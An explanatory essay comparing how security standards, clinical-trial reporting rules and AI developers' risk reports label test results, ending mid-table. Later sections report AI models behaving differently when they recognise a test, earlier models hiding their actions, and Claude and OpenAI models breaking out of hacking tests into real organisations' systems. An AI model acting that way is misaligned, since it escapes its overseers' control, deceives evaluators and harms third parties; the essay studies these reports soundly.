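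*How to obtain more than 300 rules checked* (Belarbi, 2015), a mailing-list post, describes a scan of a Linux system with every rule switched on. The system passed 42 rules and failed 48, and the tool marked the other 304 "notchecked". The system therefore passed 47% of the rules the tool evaluated, but only 11% of all the rules. Without the "notchecked" label, a reader would see 90 results and not know that more than three quarters of the checklist had not been checked.

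Adding a score hides this kind of detail again. In NIST's sample file, the same scan scores 67.5 under one scoring model and 0 under another.

The format also lets an auditor overrule the tool. In one of NIST's examples, the tool reports a failure because a setting is stricter than the value it checks for, and the auditor changes the result to a pass. The file must then record the old result, the new one, the time, the auditor's name and the reason. AI testers could keep the same record whenever a person overturns an automated grader's score.

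### VEX: giving a reason for "not affected"

When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used software component, customers want to know whether it affects their products. Suppliers can answer in a format called VEX. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, allows four answers: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A supplier that answers "affected" must also say what to do about the flaw. If a supplier has not mentioned a product, nobody may assume that it is unaffected.

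A supplier that answers "not affected" must give a reason, either in its own words or by choosing one of five standard justifications. Alrich (2023) explains that some users want to know the reason so that they can judge the danger more cautiously than the supplier did. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines the five:

- The product does not contain the component.
- It contains the component but not the flawed code.
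- It contains the flawed code but never runs it.
- It runs the code, but an attacker cannot control it.
- Built-in protections block the attack.

For example, programs that used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers were safe from Heartbleed, a flaw in another part of the library, because they never ran the flawed code.

Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. A flaw cannot affect a product that lacks the flawed component, but a protection may fail when someone invents a new attack. CISA counts a protection only if attackers cannot subvert it, users cannot switch it off, and it completely prevents exploitation by known routes. CISA does not consider attacks that combine the flaw with future or unknown flaws. DefectDojo, a tool for tracking vulnerabilities, preserves some of this distinction by recording a protected product as "mitigated" and a missing component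 as "out of scope".

Suppliers do not always use the labels as CISA defines them. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* page says that, for its hardened software packages, the company avoids "fixed" because scanners may handle that label inconsistently. When Docker repairs a flaw without changing the version number, it writes "not affected" and gives built-in protections as the reason. The customer is just as safe, but the label does not show that Docker repaired a flaw in the code. CISA describes the justifications as assertions, which readers are free to reject.

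### Common Criteria: stating how strong the attacker is

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls. For each requirement, the evaluator gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Every verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator has done the work needed to give a pass or fail. The product passes overall only if it passes every part of the evaluation, so it cannot pass while any part is unfinished.

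The standard also labels each weakness according to how strong an attacker must be to use it. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. If an attacker of the strength assumed for the product could carry out the attack in the product's intended setting, the weakness is exploitable and the product fails. If only a stronger attacker could, the weakness is a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass.

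A pass therefore means that the evaluators found no way for an attacker of a stated strength to break into the product in a stated setting. This is close to what an AI developer should mean by "ruled out". The evaluators list residual vulnerabilities in their technical report, but someone who hears only that the product passed will not know about them.

### CVSS: severity is not risk

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the non-profit organisation FIRST, rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that the base score depends partly on whether an attacker needs special privileges or a user's cooperation, and on how much the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Users can then adjust the score for current threats and for their own environment. If they don't, the calculation assumes the highest severity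 for both, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

The base score therefore describes a worst case for a system in general and does not measure how likely an attack is on a particular company. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that nobody should use it alone to assess risk, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

Most organisations nevertheless rely on the base score, according to experts cited in Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. More than half of the 25,000 or so flaws disclosed in 2022 had high or critical base scores, so the score does little to help a company decide what to repair first. The PCI Security Standards Council also blurred the distinction in 2015, when it described vulnerability scans as reporting "potential risks" ranked by base score.

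A low score can mislead too. In one of the council's examples, a tester obtained login details by manipulating a website's error message. An earlier scan had not flagged this weakness because its base score was low.

The base score is still useful because the supplier of a component cannot know how every customer has set up its network. A worst-case figure is reasonable to publish if readers can see that it is one. Version 4.0 therefore names the score according to what went into it. "CVSS-B" uses only the base questions, while "CVSS-BTE" also includes threats and the environment. Rapid7 (2023) says that CVSS-BTE comes much closer to measuring risk.

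### One flaw under four sets of labels

Suppose a hotel's booking software uses an outside library to resize photos that guests upload. The library has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server by uploading a specially made image. The booking software stops the known attack by rebuilding every image before passing it to the library.

| Vocabulary | Label for the flaw | What the label preserves | What it loses |
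|---|---|---|---|
| XCCDF | "fail" on a rule that requires a newer version of the library, or "error" if the scanner could not open the folder | Whether the check ran | Whether anyone could exploit the flaw |
| VEX | "not affected", because built-in protections exist | Why the known attack fails | How hard anyone tried to defeat the protection |
| Common Criteria | "residual vulnerability", if only attackers stronger than those assumed could defeat the protection | How strong an attacker the product withstands | The flaw itself, if readers see only "pass" |
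| CVSS | a base score of 9.3 | How bad the flaw could be | The protection, and whether attackers are using the flaw |

A journalist could write "critical flaw in hotel software" based on the CVSS score, the supplier could reply that its product is "not affected", and both would be using the labels correctly.

A protection can be strong enough for a product to pass a Common Criteria evaluation but too weak to justify the label "not affected" in VEX. Suppose the evaluators find that a team of experts can defeat the image-rebuilding step in three months. The product may still pass, because the evaluation assumes weaker attackers. But the supplier can no longer cite that step to justify "not affected", because CISA requires a protection that attackers cannot subvert.

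A few plain sentences convey most of the information that separate labels leave out: "The library has a critical flaw. Our software blocks the known attack, but a team of experts got past this protection in three months. We have since updated the library but have not yet repeated the test."

### Which labels work for an AI model

Most software flaws are in a particular piece of code. Once a programmer corrects that code, the attack that relied on the flaw fails every time, and a tester can often confirm this with a few attempts. A model's harmful answers usually don't come from one particular part of the model, and further training may only make them rarer.

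The labels that describe the testing itself work equally well for AI. "Notchecked", "notselected", "error", "inconclusive" and "under investigation" record how far the testers got, whatever system they were testing. "Notapplicable" needs a little more care because it can stop being true when the system changes. A test of attacks hidden in web pages does not apply to a chatbot that cannot open web pages, but it applies once someone connects the chatbot to a browser.

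The labels "pass" and "fail" need a failure rate and a number of attempts, both set before the test, because a model that rarely fails can pass a short test by chance.

"Fixed" is the hardest security label to apply to AI safety tests. Suppose an attack prompt drew a harmful answer in 20 of 100 attempts, and after retraining it drew none in another 100. The 95% upper limit on the new failure rate is about 3%, so the developer can say that the prompt now works much less often, but not that the problem is gone. The retest should also include new variations of the prompt, because the developer may have trained the model on the original one.

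Retraining can also change the model's behaviour in other areas, so earlier passes apply only to the old version. Under the payment card industry's rule about significant changes, the developer would have to repeat the tests. If repeating all of them costs too much, the developer can repeat some and mark the others "untested on this version".

The label "not affected" can still apply to the software around a model. A developer that removes the browsing tool can say that the component is not present. But the developer cannot similarly inspect the model's weights to confirm that a harmful tendency is absent. A filter that stops 95% of attacks would not justify the label either, because CISA requires mitigations to prevent all attacks by known routes.

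The Common Criteria's idea of attacker strength carries over well to AI safety tests, but reports should also separate the effort needed to find an attack from the effort needed to repeat it. An expert may need a month to find a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but once the prompt is public, anyone can paste it in a minute.

By analogy with CVSS, a safety report could also separate how bad a harmful answer would be from how often it occurs. If a developer published only the frequency, a rare answer that helps someone build a weapon would look less important than a common insult.

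The difference between software and AI is not absolute. Scarfone and colleagues list "race conditions" among common software flaws. These depend on timing, so an attacker may need many attempts to exploit one, and a few failed attempts would not show that a repair worked. Some AI failures also have an exact location: if a developer forgot to connect the filter to its mobile app, an engineer can find the mistake, correct it and honestly report it as fixed.

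## How clinical trials label their results

A drug rarely helps or harms everyone who takes it, so medical researchers, like testers of AI models, have to report rates. In a randomised trial, they assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but researchers can still decide afterwards which results to publish or which patients to count.

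Medicine's main safeguard against this is CONSORT, a reporting checklist first published in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current version and lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should contain. The checklist covers reporting, not design, so a bad trial can still satisfy every item. Readers then have a better chance of seeing what was wrong with it.

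### Choosing the question in advance

Researchers register a trial by describing it in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. Under CONSORT, the report should give the registration number and date so that readers can look up the original plan. Researchers may change the plan later, but the report should list any important changes, including added outcomes or analyses, and give the reasons for them.

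The plan names a primary outcome, the result that determines whether the trial met its goal. Without one, researchers could measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever looked best. If they compare a useless drug with a placebo on 20 unrelated outcomes, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

Under CONSORT, researchers should define a primary outcome by the exact measurement, the value compared (such as the final value or the change from the start), the method of summarising each group's results, and the time point. "Blood pressure" alone is too vague. For the invented chatbot test, the developer could name "the share of the 500 prompts that draw a harmful answer on the first attempt with the filter on" as the primary outcome.

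### Deciding which patients count

Suppose 100 patients get a useless drug, 100 get a placebo, and 50 in each group recover. The drug makes the 20 sickest patients in its group so nauseous that they stop taking it, and none of them recovers. If the researchers leave out those 20, the drug seems to work, because 50 of the remaining 80 patients on it recovered, or 62.5%, compared with 50% on the placebo.

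To avoid this, researchers usually follow the intention-to-treat principle and analyse all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they kept taking the treatment. Under CONSORT, trial reports should also include a flow diagram showing how many patients in each group joined, received the treatment and entered the main analysis, with a reason for every loss. A similar diagram for the chatbot test would show 500 prompts planned, 400 sent and 325 scored.

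Researchers who count everyone in a trial must still decide what to count. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US drug regulator's edition of an international guideline, uses the word "estimand" for a precise description of the effect that a trial sets out to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome and how to summarise it. It also specifies how to handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment starts, such as a patient starting another drug or dying, that change what a measurement means or make it impossible.

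Suppose 100 people with arthritis take a new painkiller for 12 weeks. Fifty improve on it alone and 20 do not. Another 20 add a second painkiller, and 15 of them improve. The last 10 leave the trial, and nobody learns whether they improved.

| Question | Treatment of the 20 who added a painkiller | Patients who improved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| How do patients do on the new drug, whatever else they take? | Use their actual results | 65 to 75 |
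| How many improve without needing anything else? | Count them as failures | 50 to 60 |
| How many would have improved if no second painkiller had been available? | Estimate what would have happened | 50 to 80 |

The FDA calls these three strategies "treatment policy", "composite variable" and "hypothetical". Researchers can also use only the measurements from before a patient adds the second painkiller, or ask how the drug affects patients who would never need one. Leaving out everyone who took a second painkiller would not answer that last question, because the patients who need one on the new drug may differ from those who need one on a placebo.

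Each answer in the table is a range because 10 patients left. FDA distinguishes missing data, which the researchers needed but did not collect, from data that an intercurrent event has made irrelevant to the question. Researchers have to assume something about missing data, and FDA warns that assuming patients who stopped treatment did as well as those who stayed on it is often implausible. The guideline therefore calls for a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions. In one kind, researchers look for the "tipping point" at which the conclusion changes. For example, if 68 of 100 patients in a comparison group improved and none left, the new painkiller does better on the table's first question only if at least four of the 10 missing patients improved.

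Refusals raise the same problem in AI tests. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 40 of the other 70. People who use the model as it is get a solution 40% of the time. But if someone removed its refusals, it might solve between 40 and 70 of the 100 tasks. A developer that gives 40% as the model's ability is actually reporting how often users get a solution. A crashed run differs from a refusal because its result is missing.

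### A non-inferiority trial, step by step

When an infection is dangerous and an effective antibiotic exists, it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo. So researchers compare a new antibiotic with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial, which tries to show that the new drug is not much worse. An AI developer that says its new model is no more dangerous than the last one is making a similar claim.

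The researchers first set a margin, the loss of benefit that the trial has to rule out. According to FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the margin can be no larger than the old drug's advantage over a placebo, since a new drug that lost all of that advantage would work no better than a placebo. The margin is usually smaller, because doctors want to keep a good part of the benefit. Suppose past trials show that the old antibiotic cures at least 20 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, and doctors want to keep at least half of that benefit. The margin is then 10 percentage points. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, recommends fixing the margin in the trial's protocol and says researchers must always justify it on clinical and statistical grounds.

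After the trial, the researchers subtract the new drug's cure rate from the old drug's. With n patients in each group and cure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

A positive difference means the new drug cured fewer people. The new drug is non-inferior if the whole interval lies below the margin, and also superior if the whole interval lies below zero. If the margin falls inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the new drug is inferior by more than doctors can accept.

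| Cured on the old drug | Cured on the new drug | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Verdict with a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 2 (−9.3 to 13.3) | Inconclusive |
| 320 of 400 | 312 of 400 | 2 (−3.6 to 7.6) | Non-inferior |
| 3,200 of 4,000 | 3,120 of 4,000 | 2 (0.2 to 3.8) | Non-inferior, but worse |
| 320 of 400 | 352 of 400 | −8 (−13.1 to −2.9) | Superior |
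| 320 of 400 | 248 of 400 | 18 (11.8 to 24.2) | Inferior |

In the first three trials, the old drug cured 80% of patients and the new one cured 78%, but the verdicts differ because the trials differ in size. With 100 patients per group, the new drug could plausibly cure 13 fewer patients in 100, which is more than the margin of 10. With 400 per group, the researchers can rule out a loss of 10 in 100. With 4,000, they can also tell that the new drug is slightly worse. "Non-inferior" is still correct, but someone who hears only that word may think the two drugs are equally good. A clearer sentence would be: "The new drug cures about two fewer patients in 100, which is within the limit of 10 that we set in advance."

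For trials like the one with 100 patients per group, FDA says that non-inferiority "is not demonstrated". "Inconclusive" is safer in a summary, because readers could take FDA's phrase to mean that the drug is inferior.

The verdict also depends on the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the trial with 400 patients per group would be inconclusive. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the results can therefore often get the verdict they want.

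### Why a weak trial makes two treatments look alike

EMA's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which would replace its older guidance, also applies the method to harms. Researchers can use it to test whether a drug increases the risk of a side effect by more than an acceptable amount. AI developers want to know something similar about a new model.

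The draft warns that a trial must have "assay sensitivity", the ability to detect a difference if there is one. Suppose the old antibiotic cures 80% of bacterial infections and the new one only 65%, but half the patients the researchers carelessly enrol have a virus instead, and 90% of those recover on either drug. The overall recovery rates are then 85% on the old drug and 77.5% on the new one. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 7.5, which is inside the margin, so with a large enough trial the researchers would declare the new drug non-inferior.

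Carelessness like this makes it harder to show that one drug is better than another, so researchers who hope to show superiority have a reason to avoid it, but in a non-inferiority trial it helps the drug pass. The intention-to-treat principle also offers less protection in non-inferiority trials. FDA notes that when patients stop their assigned drug or add another, the two groups may become more alike for reasons unrelated to the drugs.

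The draft's most direct check on assay sensitivity is to add a third group that takes a placebo, where that is ethical. If the trial can't detect a difference between the old drug and a placebo, its comparison of the old and new drugs is unreliable. AI tests have the same problem. If the prompts are too weak to elicit a dangerous ability, a new model that has it will score near zero, just like an old model that lacks it. The positive control that Kaur recommends would expose this.

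### Grading harms

Before 1983, doctors running cancer trials described side effects in their own terms, which made trials hard to compare, according to the US National Cancer Institute (NCI). NCI then introduced a common scale, now in its sixth version, *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). An adverse event is any unfavourable and unintended sign, symptom or disease that occurs around the time of a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. The scale has five grades of severity, with specific criteria for each kind of event.

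| Grade | General meaning | Example: anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with no need for treatment | Haemoglobin below normal but at least 10 g/dL |
| 2 | Moderate; may limit activities such as shopping | Haemoglobin from 8 to 10 g/dL |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening; may call for hospital care | Haemoglobin below 8 g/dL, or a need for transfusion |
| 4 | Life-threatening, with a need for urgent treatment | The same |
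| 5 | Death | Death |

The criteria leave less room for opinion than words like "mild" alone. A scale for AI tests could do the same by describing, for each hazard, what separates a vague hint from a complete set of working instructions.

"Severe" and "serious" have different meanings in medicine. Regulators call an event serious mainly because of its consequences, such as death, danger to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Lymph node pain that stops someone from washing or dressing is severe (Grade 3), but it may not be serious. *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials* (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "adverse reaction" for events that the treatment caused, so a company that reports only adverse reactions has already judged which events its drug caused.

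A report of "no serious adverse events" is stronger evidence of safety when more people took the drug. By the rule of three, finding no serious events in 50 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and finding none in 3,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%.

The length of follow-up matters just as much. If 300 patients each take a drug for one week, their use totals less than six years. If none has a serious event, the upper limit is about 52 events for every 100 patients treated for a year. If researchers follow the same 300 patients for two years and still see no serious events, the limit is 0.5. Both figures assume that the risk is constant over time. If a drug causes harm only after a year of use, a one-week trial will miss it however many patients take part.

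Under the CONSORT guidelines, trial reports should give the dates of follow-up for harms as well as for benefits. These dates can differ, as they did in a trial of the painkiller Vioxx. For an AI agent, the equivalent figures are the number of tasks it performed and how long each one lasted, since a failure that appears only after hours of work would not show up in a thousand five-minute tasks.

The number of harms a trial reports also depends on how the researchers looked for them. Some researchers ask every patient about a list of symptoms, while others wait for patients to complain. Under the CONSORT guidelines, reports should describe how the researchers defined and assessed harms. The 2001 CONSORT checklist had only one item on harms, and *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* explains that an extension followed in 2004 because trials were reporting harms poorly. Under the extension's 2022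 version, which *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* uses to grade trials, reports should also describe whether and how the researchers identified harms they hadn't planned to measure. A red team that finds an unexpected failure could likewise report both the failure and how the team found it.

### GRADE: separating size from certainty

Doctors usually rely on reviews that combine many trials. GRADE, a widely used system for such reviews, rates the certainty of the evidence and provides wording for each rating. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) recommends stating both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. The table shows its wording for the four levels of certainty, using vitamin D and falls as the example. The definitions of the levels come from *Nonpharmacological Treatment of Persistent Postconcussion Symptoms in Adults*.

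| Certainty | How close the estimate is to the true effect | If the estimate is a moderate reduction | If the estimate is little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Close, and reviewers are confident of it | "Vitamin D reduces falls" | "Vitamin D results in little to no difference in falls" |
| Moderate | Likely to be close, but possibly substantially different | "Vitamin D probably reduces falls" | "Vitamin D probably results in little to no difference in falls" |
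| Low | May be substantially different | "Vitamin D may reduce falls" | "Vitamin D may result in little to no difference in falls" |
| Very low | Likely to be substantially different | "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of vitamin D on falls" | The same |

Separate words describe the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. "May result in a large reduction" describes a large effect with weak evidence, and "reduces slightly" describes a small effect with strong evidence. A single word like "promising" could describe either result.

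Reviewers initially rate evidence from randomised trials as high certainty and evidence from other studies of treatments as low certainty. They then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that some results went unpublished.

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. The threshold is often the smallest difference that patients would consider important. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, there were 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If five deaths per 1,000 is an important difference, the whole interval is beyond the threshold and the certainty stays high, provided nothing else is wrong. The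 reviewers can then write that corticosteroids have an important benefit. If the threshold is 10 deaths, the estimate is the same but the interval includes unimportant effects, so the certainty drops to moderate and the reviewers need to add "likely".

A very wide interval can lower the rating by two levels. In patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a lower dose of corticosteroids led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues recommend writing only that the lower dose "may" reduce deaths.

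Readers do not always understand this conventional wording as intended. When Santesso and colleagues surveyed people who write and use reviews, 84 of 85 agreed that conclusions should reflect both size and certainty. But some pointed out that "may" could also mean "may not". Others thought readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain" and preferred to say that the evidence is uncertain. Guyatt and colleagues, however, use "We are very uncertain" in their table. An AI developer that adopts these words should print the definitions next to them.

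The same wording could be used for AI trials, such as the one in which Hong and colleagues gave novices AI models for laboratory work, although reviewers would normally rate all the studies on a question together. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from about 5 points lower to 11 points higher. If a change of 3 points is considered important, the estimate counts as "little to no difference", but the interval includes important changes in both directions, so the certainty falls from high to low. The result would then be reported as "Access to mid-2025 AI models may make little to no difference to how many novices complete the tasks." The trial is only indirect evidence about today's much stronger models, so for them the certainty drops again to very low.

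That sentence follows GRADE's rules but could still reassure people too much. GRADE describes the size of an effect using the best estimate, while someone worried about biological weapons will care more about a possible 11-point increase. A safety report that uses GRADE's wording should therefore give the interval in the same sentence.

### Using these labels for AI models

AI testers can adopt the rules on primary outcomes, missing data and margins almost unchanged. Registration is harder to copy. A drug trial can take years, but a developer can run an AI test many times in an afternoon, look at the scores and then register it as if it were new. A registration date therefore proves less for an AI test, unless the developer keeps a log of every earlier run and lets outsiders inspect it.

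Developers often update AI models after testing them, so earlier results may no longer apply. The EMA draft discusses a related problem in drug trials without a placebo group, which rely on the old drug working as well now as it did in earlier trials (the "constancy assumption"). AI testers can often avoid this problem by rerunning the old model with the same prompts and tools as the new one. They should also keep comparing new models with one fixed reference model. If each update is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the version before it, the fifth update could be 10 points worse than the original even though every update passed.

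Many AI safety tests have no comparison group. FDA's guideline on estimands also applies to trials with a single group, and testers can replace the margin with a maximum failure rate. If the maximum is 1%, zero failures in 300 independent prompts is just enough to pass, while zero failures in 100 is inconclusive. Such a test measures how often the model gives a harmful answer, but only an uplift trial can measure how much the answer adds to what people could already find online.

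Clinical trials also rely on blinding, in which researchers can keep patients, doctors and the people who assess the results from knowing which treatment each patient is getting. AI testers can likewise keep graders from knowing which model wrote an answer. But blinded patients still know that they are in a trial. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and blinding the graders does not prevent this.

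A comparison group does not solve this problem either, unless both models recognise the test equally often and react in the same way. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 4% of prompts in real use, but never do so when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 10% of the test prompts and the new one 60%, their measured failure rates will be 3.6% and 1.6%. The new model will appear more than twice as safe, although both give harmful answers equally often in real use.

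## How AI developers and their reviewers word conclusions about risk

Each AI developer has its own names for levels of danger and its own stock phrases, with no shared vocabulary like GRADE's. The phrases may describe either what a model can do or how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is, given the model's tendencies and the safeguards around it. A model's capabilities can look alarming even when the risk of catastrophe looks acceptable, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite its Critical rating for cyberattacks.

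Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February contains both kinds of statement. Anthropic expects to publish such a report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those only its staff use. The February edition focuses on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Category | Anthropic's view of the model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Probably has no "dangerous coherent goals" | "Very low but not negligible" |
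| Automated research | "Far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | "High levels of biology and chemistry knowledge" | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | "Not yet at the level" of helping well-resourced groups | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The two weapons categories show why readers need both columns. Anthropic thought the model had a lot of knowledge relevant to known weapons but could not yet help well-resourced groups make new ones. It still rated the risk from known weapons lower. For known weapons, it listed filters that check conversations in real time, vetting of users exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the model. For new weapons, it listed only continued monitoring of the model's abilities, and it called the threat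 "inherently uncertain".

Each company picks its own categories, so readers can't compare Anthropic's "very low" with OpenAI's "Critical". A reviewer can get around this by asking every company the same question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing the risk of "rogue deployment", which roughly means AI agents running inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

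### What each phrase claims

The table sorts the common phrases by the evidence needed to support them. The last column shows whether a reader can tell from the phrase if it means "we have not shown that the model can do this" or "we have shown that it cannot".

| Wording | What it rests on | What would change it | "Not shown" or "shown not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reached the threshold" | Tests in which the model showed the ability | A mistake in those tests | Neither, since the tests showed the ability |
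| "Has not reached the threshold" | Low scores, or a judgement by staff | Better elicitation, a harder test or a new definition | Could be either |
| "Cannot rule out" | Mixed results, or a saturated test | Strong evidence in either direction | Not shown |
| "Treated as if it had reached the threshold" | A decision to be careful | Often nothing, once the protections are in place | Not shown |
| "Could not do it" | Failed attempts, and reasons to think they were good attempts | A single success | Claims "shown not" |
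| "Very low risk" | A judgement about abilities, tendencies and safeguards together | New evidence about any of these | Could be either |

The phrase "has not reached the threshold" causes the most trouble. In February, Anthropic used a strong and a weak version of it. "Far from being able to fully automate" research implies that the model could improve a good deal before the conclusion changed, whereas "not yet at the level" implies no margin, so the next model might reach the threshold. To justify "far from", a developer needs a test on which the model scores well below the maximum. Anthropic said that it hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability, "especially as current methods saturate".

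"Cannot rule out" is a more honest way to report an unsettled result, but it covers everything from a faint suspicion to near certainty. A developer can fix this by adding its best estimate, which would distinguish "we think the model probably cannot do this, but our tests are too easy to rule it out" from "we think it probably can, but we have not seen it finish the task".

The names of protection levels can make a precaution sound like a finding. In February, Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 under "ASL-3" protections and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under less extensive "ASL-2" ones. Calling Opus 4.6 "an ASL-3 model" turns a fact about its protections into a claim about what it can do.

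Google DeepMind made a "could not" claim in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the outside reviewers thought the tests supported it only weakly. Such a claim is at least easy to refute, because one success disproves it.

A claim about something nobody has found is much harder to refute. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, examined the argument for this conclusion, which is that the assessment would probably have caught a model with consistently bad goals. The conclusion is only as strong as the assessment's chance of catching such a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance before testing that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. If the assessment would catch it 80% of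 the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 3.6%. Neither result justifies saying that the model "does not possess" such a tendency. "We found no such tendency, and we think we would have found one" would separate the observation from the assumption.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the evidence suggests that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The words in brackets make clear that Anthropic isn't claiming to have shown that the safeguards can't be broken. But like "ruled out", "extremely difficult" means little unless the developer specifies the attacker.

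### What "very low" measures

In its February summary, Anthropic gives no probabilities for its ratings. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. One reader could take "very low" to mean one chance in a hundred, while another could take it to mean one in a million. With stakes that high, they would probably disagree about whether the risk is low enough.

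The rating also depends on what the developer compares itself with. Anthropic says it considers two levels of risk in each category: the risk its models add to that from other companies' models, and the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A single word in a summary table cannot convey both. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models with equally weak filters. Each could truthfully say that it adds little risk, because an attacker it turned away could go to the other four, but the total risk could still be high.

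Even careful writers use "low" and "very low" interchangeably. After giving the four ratings above, three of which begin with "very low", Anthropic sums up by saying that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees in its executive summary that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is "low", and later agrees that it is "very low". This did no harm in 2025, because nobody was using the two terms to mark a change, but Anthropic was doing so in August 2026.

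### From "very low" to "low"

Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic has rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment four times in under a year. The first rating was a practice run, published in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The third appeared in the *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026), and the fourth in the August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), the second edition of the company's regular report.

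| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for" earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

The April rating shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen earlier versions hide what they were doing. It judged that the risk had risen but still rated it "very low". Anyone who tracked only the rating would have missed the increase in April and then seen a sudden jump in August.

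Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had described three of them two weeks earlier in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each, a Claude model taking a hacking test reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. The incidents are therefore evidence about Anthropic's oversight as well as its models, because the company already had the transcripts but didn't recognise what had happened until that review.

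The August rating is one step higher than the February one, but the two ratings cover different things. The August rating covers stronger models. Anthropic had also renamed the category from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and its definition now refers to "significantly harmful outcomes" instead of "catastrophic outcomes". A broader category would contain more risk even if nothing else had changed. A developer that wants comparable ratings could rate the old models again under the new definition.

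News coverage also caused some confusion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the category as covering "smaller hazards" than weapons, but in February Anthropic had rated the potential impact of sabotage nearly as high as that of its most serious threats. The word "low" described the chance of harm, but a reader could easily think it described how severe the harm would be.

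### The argument behind the rating

In February, Anthropic's case rested on four claims. The first two were that experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that an assessment of the model's behaviour found none. The other two were that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and that it had only a limited ability to reason without leaving a trace or to carry out long tasks.

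Most of the eight claims in the August case deal with three kinds of misalignment, which differ in whether Anthropic already knows about them and how widely they occur.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful Anthropic thinks it is | Whether Anthropic thinks safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
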